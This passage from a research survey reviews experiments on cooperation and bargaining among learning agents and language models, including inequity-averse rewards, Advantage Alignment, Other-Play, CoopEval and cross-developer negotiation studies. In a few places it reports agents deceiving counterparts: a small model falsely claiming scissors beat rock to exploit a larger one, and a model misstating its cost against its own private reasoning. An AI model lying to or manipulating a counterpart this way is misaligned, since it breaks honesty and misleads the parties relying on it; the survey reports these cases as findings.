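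Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, train agents against partners that expose their weaknesses. A partner rewarded only for making the agent fail would refuse to cooperate, and the agent would learn nothing useful. The researchers therefore require the partner's strategy to be a best response to at least one strategy the agent could have played. In the game with payoffs (4, 1) and (2, 2), this would rule out a partner that deliberately mismatches every round, but not one that always plays B or always plays S. An agent trained with both kinds of stubborn partner would probably learn to recognise them and give way.

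Some tests treat giving in to a stubborn partner as the right response. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of games for testing agents with unfamiliar partners, includes a repeated game of Bach or Stravinsky in which some partners always choose the same option, some copy and some take turns. An agent that prefers Stravinsky is supposed to notice when its partner will only choose Bach, and choose Bach too. That is the best it can do against a program that never changes, but rival developers could take advantage of an agent that gives in.

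## Experiments that build a leaning towards cooperation into the learner

Developers can build an inductive bias towards cooperation into a learner through the reward, the rule that updates the policy, the way training treats interchangeable options, a record of human behaviour, or the choice of training partners. Much of this work dates from before 2025 and used small networks, though some has newer successors. An agent that bargains with strangers needs a bias that still works when its partner has a different version of it or none, and only a few of the experiments tested this.

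### Rewards that count the other side's payoff

The most direct method is to reward an agent for its partner's gains as well as its own. *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) compared self-interested agents, rewarded for their own payoff, with prosocial agents, rewarded for the sum of both payoffs.

Two agents divided a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each. Each agent had a private value between 0 and 10 for each item. They took turns proposing a division, and either could accept the other's last proposal. If they ran out of turns, both got nothing. With a fixed limit of ten turns, the first agent could wait and then make a lopsided final offer that the second had to accept, so the researchers drew the limit at random between 4 and 10.

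The agents could send each other proposals, strings of arbitrary symbols, both or neither. A proposal committed the sender to a division, but the symbols weren't binding and had no meaning at the start, so they were a form of what economists call cheap talk. Without the proposal channel, an agent had to accept or refuse an offer it couldn't see.

| What the agents could send | Share of the largest joint payoff, self-interested pairs | Share of the largest joint payoff, prosocial pairs |
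|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 81–95% (middle half of results) | 93% |
| Symbols | 75% | 99% |
| Both | 87% | 92% |
| Neither | 77% | 95% |

Self-interested agents that could see proposals learned to compromise and divided the value about equally. When they had only symbols, they mostly repeated a single one, and sometimes one agent took everything and sometimes the other did. Prosocial agents used the symbols as a code. The researchers trained a classifier to predict the second agent's private values from the messages, and it was right 81 percent of the time for prosocial pairs, 25 percent for self-interested pairs, and 20 percent without any messages. This fits the theory of private information, since an agent that shares its partner's goal loses nothing by revealing what it wants.

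But prosocial pairs did almost as well without any communication. The sum of the payoffs doesn't depend on who receives them, so one agent can take every item it values at all and the pair will still score well. This is harmless if one owner controls both agents, but separate principals would care a lot about who got the items.

All these agents had trained with the partners they met in the test. In another experiment, Cao and colleagues trained one agent with a community of ten, some self-interested and some prosocial, and then tested it with the prosocial ones. In a community with a single prosocial member, a self-interested agent that moved first and used proposals got 81 percent of the value available to it. This rose to 96 percent when each partner had a name tag, because the agent could learn which partner to exploit. Only one community of prosocial agents developed a useful code, and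 each pair in it used the symbols differently, even though all the pairs shared one member.

An inequity-averse reward does depend on who gains. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* extends the two-player formula to N players whose payoffs arrive at different times:

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

eᵢ(t) = γλ · eᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t)

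Here rᵢ is player i's latest payoff, and eᵢ is a running total of that player's payoffs in which older ones count less, because only a fraction γλ of the total carries over at each step. The sums run over the other players. Suppose γλ is 0.9, and a seller gains 70 cents one week and 30 the next while the buyer gains 30 and then 70. The seller is 40 cents ahead after the first week, but after the second the seller's running total is 93 and the buyer's is 97. The formula therefore penalizes players only slightly for taking turns.

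The researchers trained groups of five agents in two games played on a grid. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some players leave the orchard to clear waste from its water supply. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if the players pick too many in one place. Players can also fine each other. Agents that disliked being ahead cooperated more in Cleanup, provided enough of the group shared the dislike. A dislike of being behind worked better in Harvest, even if only one of the five agents had it, because that agent fined the others for taking too much.

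The best settings were α = 5 and β = 0.05, but in a price negotiation they would make an agent reject some profitable deals. Suppose the agent is offered a share x of the rice's $1 surplus, and x is less than half. Its reward for accepting is x − 5(1 − 2x), which is negative when x is below 5/11, so it would reject anything under about 45 cents. Yet it would accept 70 cents, because being ahead by 40 cents lowers its reward by only 2 cents. Two such agents would have to settle near the middle. If one of them met a stranger that held out for 60 cents, the same dislike of being behind that protected the shared orchard would prevent a sale.

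### Risk aversion and unequal information

A developer can also change how an agent weighs uncertain outcomes. In 2020, Schmid, Belzner and colleagues studied this in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Bargaining under Risk and Asymmetric Information*. Two agents divided a grid by walking over its cells to mark them, and each agent's share was the fraction of cells it had marked. If either stepped on a cell the other had marked, the episode ended and both got a reward of −1.

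The agents estimated the whole range of returns that each move might bring. A risk-averse agent then judged a move by the average of its worst outcomes instead of the average of all its outcomes. After 120,000 training episodes, the more risk-averse an agent was, the smaller its own share and the larger its partner's, as bargaining theory predicts. Risk aversion might well help two agents that have never met avoid a breakdown, but the more cautious one would get a smaller share.

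In a second experiment, a seller's agent and a buyer's agent had to agree on a price for items of good or poor quality, and only the seller's agent knew the quality. A good item was worth 0.4 to the seller and 0.6 to the buyer, and a poor one 0.1 and 0.3, so both sides could gain from every sale. But a buyer's agent that doesn't know the quality may bid only 0.3, the value of a poor item, and the seller's agent won't sell a good item at that price. The lack of information was enough to prevent deals that would have benefited both sides. Agreements were rarest when good and poor items were about equally common, and the problem was worse if the buyer valued good items only slightly more than poor ones. The agents in both experiments had trained together, so agents that hadn't might do worse.

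### Learning rules that encourage reciprocity

An agent with a purely selfish reward can still learn to cooperate if its learning rule takes the partner's reactions into account. LOLA does this by calculating how the partner will learn, but the computation required grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for large models. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari et al., 2024) presents a method that needs much less computation.

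An action's advantage is how much more an agent can expect to earn by taking it than by behaving as usual in the same position. An ordinary learner makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. An Advantage Alignment learner replaces its own advantage at time t, written A₁(t), with

A₁(t) + βγ · S(t) · A₂(t), where S(t) = Σ γ^(t−k) · A₁(k), summed over all earlier times k

A₂(t) is the partner's advantage, β sets the weight of the extra term, and γ makes older events count for less. S(t) measures how well the interaction has gone for the agent so far. Suppose a seller's agent loses 0.5 by making a concession, the buyer's agent gains 1, and βγ is 0.5. If S is 2, the total is −0.5 + 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 0.5, so the concession becomes more likely. If S is −2, the total is −1.5 and the concession becomes less likely. The agent learns to concede more after good treatment and less after bad treatment,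 much like tit-for-tat.

Duque and colleagues tested the method in a negotiation game. In each round, both agents state how much they want of each item on a scale from 0 to 5. An agent that asks for p of an item it values at v, while its partner asks for q, gets

p · v / max(5, p + q)

Suppose two agents are dividing two items, and each agent values a different item at 5 and the other at 1. If both agents ask for 5 of the item they value more and 0 of the other, each gets 5. If both ask for 5 of everything, each gets 3. If only one asks for 5 of everything, it gets 5.5 and its partner gets 2.5. The game therefore has the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

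Self-interested agents trained with PPO, the algorithm Renting used, learned to ask for everything. PPO agents that shared the sum of the payoffs cooperated with each other but let the self-interested ones exploit them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and resisted exploitation by a program that always asked for everything. But training was unstable, and the researchers used each agent's best version from training instead of its last.

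In the original version of this game, agents that failed to agree got nothing. Duque and colleagues changed the rules so that every round gives a reward, and made both sides' values public, so the agents couldn't miss a deal and had only one obvious way to cooperate. Duque and colleagues also prove that their extra term is zero when the agents are at an equilibrium. In the game with payoffs (4, 1) and (2, 2), each agreement is an equilibrium, so the method would not move a pair of agents from one to the other. Separate training runs could still settle on different agreements, as the LOLA agents did.

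A seven-player version of Harvest provides better evidence about play with strangers. Five copies of an Advantage Alignment agent shared the orchard with two unfamiliar players that took as much as they could. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a strong self-interested learner scores 1, the best of ten trained agents scored 1.63, and no other method scored above 0.94.

Later researchers have applied the method to larger problems. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) restates the formula for any number of players. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues used the method to train Qwen 2.5 7B, a small language model, in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025).

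One of their games, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation and private information. In each round, two agents divide ten coins. Each gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the one with the winning hand values each coin at 10 while the other values it at 1. The agents exchange messages, then simultaneously state how many coins they want. If their requests add up to more than ten, the coins are divided in proportion to the requests. Their combined score is highest if both tell the truth and the winner takes all the coins, which gives each agent 50 points a round on average.

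| First agent | Second agent | First agent's points | Second agent's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | Self-interested | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Prosocial | Prosocial | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Prosocial | Self-interested | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Self-interested | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Prosocial | 44.9 | 37.1 |

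Prosocial agents did best with each other and worst against self-interested agents. Advantage Alignment agents gave up some of the possible gain from cooperation but lost little to a self-interested partner. They also exploited prosocial partners to some extent.

The agents in the mixed pairs had trained separately, though they ran on the same base model. But when two Advantage Alignment agents met, they always came from the same training run, so the results don't show whether two such agents from different runs would understand each other's messages or tolerate each other's punishments. Two of the eight runs ended in greedy behaviour. With the same settings on another model, Olmo3 7B, all three runs broke down and the model's output became malformed.

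Learning rules of this family don't always lead to cooperation. In *Cooperative Agents*, the Cooperative AI Foundation gives the example of two friends choosing a concert, one of whom prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Each gets 2 for going together to the concert they prefer, 1 for going together to the other, and nothing for going separately. If the friend who prefers Stravinsky never goes to Bach, a partner who learns from experience never gets a reward for choosing Bach and learns to choose Stravinsky. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* reports that language models can also steer learning opponents towards outcomes that favour the models, as they did in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and a guessing game. In other games, they steered opponents towards mutual benefit. An agent that stops learning before release can't be steered in this way afterwards, unless it adapts to its partner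 during the conversation.

### Removing arbitrary conventions

In the ten-lever game, agents from separate training runs fail to coordinate because each pair has picked its own lever. Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues proposed in 2020, prevents this by shuffling the labels during training. What one agent sees as lever 3 might be lever 7 for its partner, and the labels change from game to game. Plans to meet at one of the identical levers now usually fail, so the agents learn to choose the one lever worth 0.9. Formally, they maximise

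the average over all relabellings φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where π₁ and π₂ are the two agents' policies, φ is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, and J is the reward they share.

Hu and colleagues tested Other-Play agents with partners they had not trained with. In the lever game, pairs of Other-Play agents from separate runs always scored 0.9. In Hanabi, Other-Play agents did better than ordinary self-play agents, and early results with human partners also favoured Other-Play. The researchers prove that if one developer uses Other-Play, the other can't do better by using a different method, as long as nothing outside the game helps the agents tell identical options apart.

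Other-Play needs a list of the game's symmetries, which can be very hard to find. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) avoided the need for this list by training a chain of policies, each learning to respond to the one before, and got competitive results with unfamiliar partners. Wolski and colleagues (2026) paired agents across different implementations, providing more recent evidence that training can remove arbitrary conventions.

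All these results come from games in which both players receive the same reward. A developer who wants to use Other-Play for bargaining first has to combine two payoffs into one. In the game with payoffs (4, 1) and (2, 2), how the developer combines them already determines whether the agents learn B or S, and there are no identical options for Other-Play to shuffle. Another developer might combine the payoffs differently.

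Symmetry can also make a deal harder to reach when each side keeps its own payoff. The two concerts differ only in which friend prefers them, so a rule that treats the friends alike can't select one. If both friends choose at random, they meet half the time and average 0.75 each, whereas taking turns would give each 1.5. An option that suits both sides equally, such as an even split of the rice surplus, avoids the problem, but there may be no such option when their positions are unequal.

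### Staying close to human play

Two developers can give their agents similar conventions without communicating, by training them on similar human behaviour. Researchers at Meta developed this idea for Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players form alliances, promise each other support and sometimes break those promises. The Cooperative AI Foundation points out that the game is zero-sum overall, but that in many situations some of the players gain by cooperating.

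Their method, piKL, dates from 2022. It starts with a model that predicts what people would do and then shifts its predictions towards moves that earn more:

π(a) is proportional to τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

Here τ(a) is the predicted probability that a person would choose action a, Q(a) is the expected payoff, and λ controls how closely the agent follows people. Suppose people in the seller's position ask $1.50 for the rice 80 percent of the time and $1.70 the rest, and the agent's expected payoff is 40 cents at the lower price and 50 cents at the higher. If λ is 0.1, the agent asks $1.50 about 60 percent of the time. If λ is 0.02, it asks $1.70 about 97 percent of the time and rarely follows the human convention.

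Cicero, which Meta presented later that year, combined planning of this kind with a language model that wrote and read messages. Meta reported that Cicero scored more than twice the human average over 40 games in an anonymous online league. The games tested how well Cicero worked with people who had not trained with it, but they did not test how it would bargain with another company's agent.

Human data can supply a shared convention only if people have one. Ideas of an acceptable split differ between societies, and an agent trained on one market's records could reject another market's normal prices. Two developers may also choose different values of λ. Language models similarly learn patterns of human behaviour from their training text, but later training can weaken them.

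### Training with varied partners

An agent that practises only with copies of itself never has to work out what kind of partner it has. Weis and colleagues made this necessary by mixing the partners. In repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas of 100 rounds, each learner played half its games against another learner and half against simple programs with randomly chosen rules, without being told which kind of partner it had. Over ten training runs with each of two learning algorithms, the learners came to cooperate with each other.

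The researchers also tested their explanation that agents which adapt to a partner can put pressure on each other. They stopped training an agent that had learned to adapt to the simple programs, then trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned to extort the first by rewarding it just enough to keep it cooperating while taking the larger share. When the researchers paired two agents that had both learned extortion, each pushed the other to cooperate more, and further training strengthened the effect.

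When the researchers told the learners who their partners were, cooperation collapsed into mutual defection. The learners no longer had to adapt during the game, so they couldn't put pressure on each other. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, name tags that showed agents whom they were facing had also helped self-interested agents exploit prosocial partners.

Training against varied opponents doesn't always produce cooperation by itself. Piche and colleagues had their agents play against their current version and a store of earlier ones. In a game about dividing hats, books and balls, agents trained with both this store and the Advantage Alignment term averaged 111 points. Those trained with only the term averaged 83, about the same as greedy agents, and every run with only the store ended in greedy play. Earlier versions of one agent are probably a much narrower group than programs with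 random rules, which may explain why the results differ from those of Weis and colleagues. The two studies also used very different networks and learning methods.

Weis and colleagues studied only the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the learners that cooperated had trained together. When two learners pressure each other in that game, the obvious outcome is mutual cooperation, but in the rice sale they could end up at any price between $1 and $2, or both hold out. Training with a mixed group of partners would teach an agent to bargain with strangers only if the group included partners with different ideas of a fair price.

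### Whether the leaning can last

A bias towards cooperation can cost the principal money. The Cooperative AI Foundation notes that most people and companies would choose an assistant that protects their own interests over one that always puts the common good first. It also sets students an exercise on why companies would avoid training inequity aversion into their agents without outside pressure or an agreement between firms. The reason is visible in Trust-and-Split, where the prosocial agents averaged 17.5 points against self-interested partners but would have earned 27.5 by being self-interested themselves.

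Further training can also remove the bias. Piche and colleagues trained language models from several families with ordinary reinforcement learning, and all of them ended up greedy in all three games tested, even those that had begun by cooperating. Models that keep their original habits can be exploited. In Trust-and-Split, a small model learned to do this to GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model that the researchers ran with little reasoning. The small model sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, and the larger model accepted this.

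This objection is much stronger against unconditional generosity than against reciprocity. When Piche and colleagues trained a new agent to maximize its own reward against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, it learned to cooperate, because greedy play earned less. So a company could adopt a reciprocal agent out of self-interest. But in a bargaining problem, two reciprocal agents with different standards may still punish each other, as some of the amTFT agents did.

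Tewolde argues in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the designer of an open marketplace can't assume that every agent has had cooperative training, or that the training will survive pressure to earn more. He proposes changing the rules of the interaction instead, so that selfish agents also gain by cooperating. He introduces CoopEval, a 2026 benchmark that compares several such changes using six language models. A score of 0 means that everyone defects, and 1 means that everyone cooperates.

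Without any special rules, the models averaged 0.072. The average rose to 0.587 with repeated play against the same partner, 0.695 when agents could delegate their choice to a mediator, and 0.801 with contracts that transfer payoffs according to what each agent does. Showing agents their partners' past behaviour helped much less. These scores depend on how the researchers implemented each rule, and Tewolde treats the ranking as a starting point.

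He also simulated a market in which models that earn more become more common. Without special rules, GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated, disappeared and the average fell to 0.021. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the average rose above 0.99. Selection can therefore eliminate a cooperative leaning or reinforce cooperation, depending on the rules.

Changing the rules doesn't settle who gets more, however. Tewolde and his colleagues prove that each of these mechanisms can sustain any outcome that every player strictly prefers to some equilibrium of the original game. In the game with payoffs (4, 1) and (2, 2), there is an equilibrium in which both agents choose at random and average about 1.33 and 0.67. Both agreements are better than that for both sides, so each mechanism can sustain either one, and the theorem doesn't determine which. CoopEval's agents propose contracts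 and vote on which to use, but two agents that each insist on their own contract would have the same dispute they had over the price.

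## Controlled experiments that pair different language models

When agents from two companies fail to reach a deal, one of them may bargain badly with everyone, or the two may be a poor match. Researchers can tell these cases apart by comparing the mixed pair's results with each model's results against a copy of itself.

In an invented example, every negotiation has a price that would suit both sides. Two copies of model A agree in 90 percent of cases, two copies of model B in 80 percent, and A and B together in 70 percent. If each model had the same strengths and weaknesses with every partner, A and B should agree about 85 percent of the time, the average of 90 and 80. The 15-point shortfall is the mixing effect. If two copies of model C agree in only 50 percent of cases, and A and C agree in 70 percent, there is no shortfall, because 70 is the average of 90 and 50. A agrees with C no more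 often than with B, but C's general weakness is enough to explain the result with C.

### Testing for a mixing effect

As with the cross-play score, the mixed pair has to play both ways round, because a model may be better at selling than at buying. If AB is the agreement rate when A sells to B, then

mixing effect = ½ · (AB + BA) − ½ · (AA + BB)

To see why this works, suppose each model adds a fixed amount s to the agreement rate when it sells and a fixed amount b when it buys. AB + BA is then s(A) + b(B) + s(B) + b(A), and AA + BB is the sum of the same four amounts, so the mixing effect is zero however much the models differ. A nonzero effect means that a model's contribution depends on its partner. If same-model pairs averaged 85 percent agreement, and A and B agreed 75 percent of the time with A selling and 65 percent with B selling, testing only one arrangement would give a shortfall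 of 10 or 20 points instead of 15.

The same formula works for the share of surplus realised, which is more informative when almost every negotiation ends in a deal. The effect can also be positive, because two stubborn copies of the same model may deadlock when either would have settled with a more flexible partner. In Renting's tournament, the effect was very large and negative for the hand-written programs MiCROAgent and ProcrastinAgent, which both did far worse against each other than against their own copies.

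Even a large effect can be hard to detect in a small sample. With 100 negotiations for each of the three pairings of A and B, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 15-point shortfall runs from about 5 to 25 points. With 30 each, it runs from about −4 to 34, so the experimenter couldn't rule out a shortfall of zero. The pairings also need the same scenarios, instructions and information, and each model should open equally often.

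Many experiments can't test this because they never put different kinds of bargainers together. Qian and colleagues, for instance, kept people, language models and Bayesian agents in separate groups.

### Flagship models from three developers

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* paired OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini-3-Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max with each other in both roles, and with copies of themselves. It ran 240 negotiations for each arrangement, using the same prompts throughout.

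A seller that makes a product for $30 a unit negotiates with a buyer that resells it for $60. They have to agree on a quantity and a total payment. The buyer's agent knows whether demand is high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40. The seller's agent knows only that the two are equally likely. Both agents know everything else, including how much value each side loses with every round of delay. They take turns making offers and sending messages for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they don't agree.

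The benchmark is a Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side plays its best strategy given its beliefs and updates them correctly after every offer. In this equilibrium, a high-demand buyer accepts the seller's opening offer, and a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer that ends the bargaining in the second round. Language models that opened as sellers behaved differently. In self-play, they proposed about 60 units on average, midway between the two levels of demand.

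The total surplus depends only on the quantity, because the payment just moves money from one side to the other. If demand is normally distributed, the best order for a high-demand buyer is 80 units, and settling on 60 loses about 17 percent of the surplus.

All 1,440 mixed negotiations ended in a deal, as did all the flagship models' negotiations with their own copies, so mixing models had no effect on the agreement rate. Applying the formula to the study's surplus figures gives small losses.

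| Pair | Surplus realised with own copies, average of the two models | Surplus realised by the mixed pair | Mixing effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro | 99.0% | 98.7% | −0.3 points |
| Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max | 99.3% | 96.5% | −2.8 points |
| GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max | 98.5% | 95.1% | −3.4 points |

Most of the loss came from negotiations in which Qwen3-Max was the seller. These realised 91.9 percent of the surplus with GPT-5.2 as the buyer and 94.0 percent with Gemini-3-Pro. The researchers attribute this to Qwen's inefficiency as a seller. But Qwen realised 98.7 percent when it sold to its own copy, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro each realised more than 98 percent with their own copies. The weakness appeared only when Qwen sold to another developer's model, so mixing models does seem to have had an effect, though it reduced the surplus by a few percent and didn't prevent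 any deals.

Breakdowns were unlikely in this setting because neither side had an outside option, a profitable contract always existed, and the agents shared nearly all the relevant facts. The same models might fail to agree more often if each had a private limit or an alternative supplier.

Agents that always reach agreement can still accept bad contracts. When negotiating with a copy of itself, GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, accepted terms that lost money for one side in 36.2 percent of cases, despite instructions to refuse them. The flagship models never did this with their own copies, but they did it three times in negotiations between different models, always with Qwen as the seller.

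### Who gets the surplus

The models affected the division of the surplus far more than its size. The table shows the buyer's share for every combination.

| | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini-3-Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 sells | 37.9% | 54.3% | 59.1% |
| Gemini-3-Pro sells | 43.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-Max sells | 66.4% | 79.0% | 91.4% |

Replacing a GPT-5.2 buyer with a Gemini buyer raises the buyer's share by 11 to 16 points, whichever model is selling. Replacing a Gemini seller with a Qwen seller raises the buyer's share by 23 to 30 points, whichever model is buying. Adding a fixed effect for the seller to one for the buyer predicts the buyer's share in all nine pairings to within 3 points. A company's choice of model therefore makes a large difference to its share, but the particular combination of models has little additional effect.

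Self-play can hide a model's bargaining strength. Two copies of Gemini-3-Pro divide the surplus almost equally because both are equally firm. Against the other developers' models, Gemini took an average of 66.7 percent of the surplus as the buyer and 47.9 percent as the seller, more than either of those models took in the same role.

Anthropic's trial market, Project Deal, suggested that a more capable agent gets better terms. The supply-chain results agree for models from the same developer. In 480 negotiations between GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 did better in both roles, partly by holding out longer. It took 52.3 percent of the surplus as the buyer, and as the seller it left GPT-5-mini only 35.2 percent. Every negotiation ended in a deal, and the mixed pairs realised slightly more of the surplus (96.8 percent) than pairs of identical models (96.1 percent). Capability did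 not reliably predict results between models from different developers. Qwen3-Max realised nearly all the surplus when paired with a copy of itself, but as the seller it gave most of the surplus to the buyer, whichever model that was.

Instructions could matter more than the choice of model. In the mixed negotiations, buyers took 80.6 percent of the surplus when delay cost the seller more and 46.1 percent when it cost the buyer more. The Bayesian benchmark predicts 91.4 and 13.1 percent, so the shares moved in the predicted direction but stayed closer to an even split. The researchers report that patience accounted for 90 percent of the explained variation in buyers' shares in self-play. However, all the factors in that analysis together explained only about 15 percent of the total variation, and the analysis grouped models by capability rather than by developer.

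How agents communicate also affects the split. When two copies of GPT-5-mini could exchange only numerical offers, the buyer's share rose from 41.9 to 51.3 percent. If two companies each write their own prompts and choose their own message format, an uneven deal between their agents is weak evidence about the base models.

### Message formats and protocols

Two agents may also fail to agree because one misreads the other's messages. Protocols such as Google's Agent2Agent standardise how agents from different companies find each other and exchange messages, but don't check whether an offer follows the rules of a negotiation. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) built a program that checks each message, and repairs it if necessary, before it reaches the other agent.

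Two language models each completed 30 trials in free conversation, 30 with structured messages, and 30 with structured messages plus the check. In free conversation, one model reached agreement about 97 percent of the time and the other 93.3 percent, a difference of one deal. Structured messages raised both rates to 100 percent, and the check made the outcomes less variable.

An earlier analysis showed a much larger gap between the two models because the software that read the transcripts failed to recognise some agreements. In a mixed experiment, the same mistake could produce a false mixing effect, since two models may word an acceptance differently. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* guarded against this by having a second language model, from another developer, reread 300 transcripts, and the two readings always agreed on whether there was a deal.

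Albayaydh and Zhao report results separately for each model, so they compare the models' abilities but don't measure the effect of mixing them. Their auction experiment does suggest one way mixing could cause trouble. In a sealed-bid auction whose rules make it best to bid one's true value, one model did so in all 30 trials. The other bid close to its true value but matched it exactly only once. The item still always went to the right bidder. But if both models bid in the same market, a designer who assumed that all agents bid their true values would be wrong about one company's agents.

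### Choosing a model when the other side is choosing too

A principal usually can't choose the other side's model, so it needs to know how its own would do against the models others are likely to use. Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues studied this in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* by having language models divide a set of items that the two sides might value differently. They treated each model as a strategy a principal could adopt, estimated the resulting game from the models' negotiations, and looked for equilibria. Renting's analysis of the 2022 tournament programs addressed the same question.

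A mixing effect can change whether a company gains by switching models, as the invented models A and B illustrate. Suppose every deal creates a surplus of $1 and the two sides split it equally. A principal earns an average of 45 cents per negotiation if both sides use A, 40 cents if both use B, and 35 cents in a mixed pair. If everyone else uses B, a company that switches to A lowers its own earnings from 40 cents to 35, so the whole market can stay with the worse model. Without the mixing effect, a mixed pair would agree 85 percent of the time and each side would earn 42.5 cents, so switching from B to A would always raise a company's earnings.

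An equilibrium of this kind doesn't by itself isolate the effect of mixing models. A model may earn little against a certain partner because it fails to reach deals, accepts a small share or divides the items badly, and the payoff combines all three. To separate them, a researcher would also have to compare the agreement rate and total surplus for each pairing.

### Knowing what the other side wants

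The Bayesian benchmark in the supply-chain game depends on what each side can infer about the other. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) at Salesforce tested whether agents reach better deals when they are told the other side's priorities. The agents negotiated the sale of a car over ten terms, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty, and each had its own private weights for them. The researchers gave a ranked list of the other side's priorities to neither agent, only the buyer's agent, only the seller's agent, or both. They ran 100 negotiations in each of the four conditions with Qwen3-235B on both sides, and repeated the experiments with DeepSeek-R1.

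Each side's score ran from 0, its walk-away point, to 1, its ideal contract. The two scores added up to 1.096 on average when neither agent had the list and 1.148 when both did, so the list helped slightly overall. But it didn't reliably help the side that received it. When only the seller's agent had the list, the seller did worse and the buyer did better than when neither agent had it.

In their written reasoning, informed agents identified the other side's priorities early and accurately, but they used this knowledge poorly when making offers. A seller that knows the buyer wants the car quickly can offer early delivery in return for a higher price. The agents often made such concessions without gaining anything they valued in exchange. When the researchers required each agent to name something to give and something to ask for before every offer, individual offers looked more strategic,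 but the final contracts were no more efficient.

Both agents in each negotiation ran on the same model, so the experiment can't show the effect of pairing different models. It also provides little evidence about breakdowns, because each agent's walk-away point was set at the worst contract in its permitted range, which made almost any deal better than none. The most useful result for anyone planning a mixed experiment is that the final contract depended much more on the first price either agent named than on what the two sides valued. If one developer's model habitually opens with an extreme price, it may get better terms for that reason alone. An experimenter could check this by giving both models the same opening offer.

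Turn order can have a similar influence, depending on the rules. It made little difference in the supply-chain game, where buyers took 54.1 percent of the surplus in self-play when they opened and 52.8 percent when they didn't. It mattered much more in a game in *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), where one agent named a price and the other could only accept or refuse. When two copies of GPT-5.1 knew each other's price limits, sellers took 97.3 percent of the surplus in completed deals if they made the offer and 0.4 percent if they received it. With six messages, the figures were 74.5 and 32.6 percent. An experiment that always let one developer's model go first in a single-offer game would measure the advantage of going first.

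### When full disclosure prevents deals

Erdogan and colleagues tested ten language models in three kinds of market, varying only what the agents knew. With coarse information, agents learned general facts about the others, such as which buyer valued the item most. With full disclosure, they learned everyone's exact values and costs.

Full disclosure did the most damage in auctions. Three buyers and three sellers each submitted one final price. The rules paired the highest bid with the lowest ask, then the next highest with the next lowest, and each pair traded under the same midpoint rule as in the rice example. Suppose a buyer values the item at 80 and a seller can supply it for 30. If neither knows the other's figure, the buyer might bid 65 and the seller ask 45, and they trade at 55. If each knows the other's figure, the seller may ask 70 and the buyer bid 40, because each knows the other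 would still gain at that price. The bid is then below the ask, so they don't trade.

When all information was disclosed, total gains fell for nine of the ten models in auctions among their own copies. Claude Opus 5.5 agents went from 94.6 percent of the available gains to 64.1 percent, and Grok 4.7 agents from 97.4 to 62.1 percent. The right buyers and sellers still met, since trades between every profitable pair would have realised more than 99 percent of the gains. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, private information causes missed deals, but these agents missed more deals when nothing was private. They were in effect playing the Nash demand game, in which two players each demand a share and get nothing if their demands add up to more than the total.

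The researchers also tested all six pairings of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.3. In each pairing, one model supplied all the buyers and the other all the sellers, and then they swapped roles. Full disclosure lowered total gains for every pairing, by 4.9 to 14.6 points. Each comparison isolates the effect of disclosure because it changes the information but keeps the pair the same. It doesn't show whether a mixed pair trades less than two copies of either model would.

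The results suggest that disclosure can be more harmful between different models than between copies of the same model. Among its own copies, GPT-5.1 lost 7.9 points with full disclosure and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 1.6, an average of about 5. When paired with each other, they lost between 7.7 and 12.7 points in each of the three types of auction. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the only model that gained from disclosure among its own copies, but every pairing of it with a different model lost points. This evidence is tentative because each condition had only 30 auctions and the confidence intervals don't account for how much a model's answers vary when it repeats the same auction.

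In other markets, more information sometimes helped. When a buyer and a seller bargained over one item and the surplus was small, full disclosure improved the results of all six mixed pairs on a score that combined agreement with an even split. A narrow range of acceptable prices is easy to miss if neither side knows where it is. In one negotiation without disclosure, Claude Sonnet 5 was selling an item that cost it 22.4 to supply and was worth 26.6 to GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 offered 25. Claude replied that this was below its cost, although its private reasoning had noted a profit of 2.6. GPT-5.1 concluded that the cost was probably above 25 and made a final offer of 26, which Claude refused even though both would have profited. The case illustrates the problem of private information. It doesn't show a mismatch between the models, because two copies of either one might have failed in the same way.

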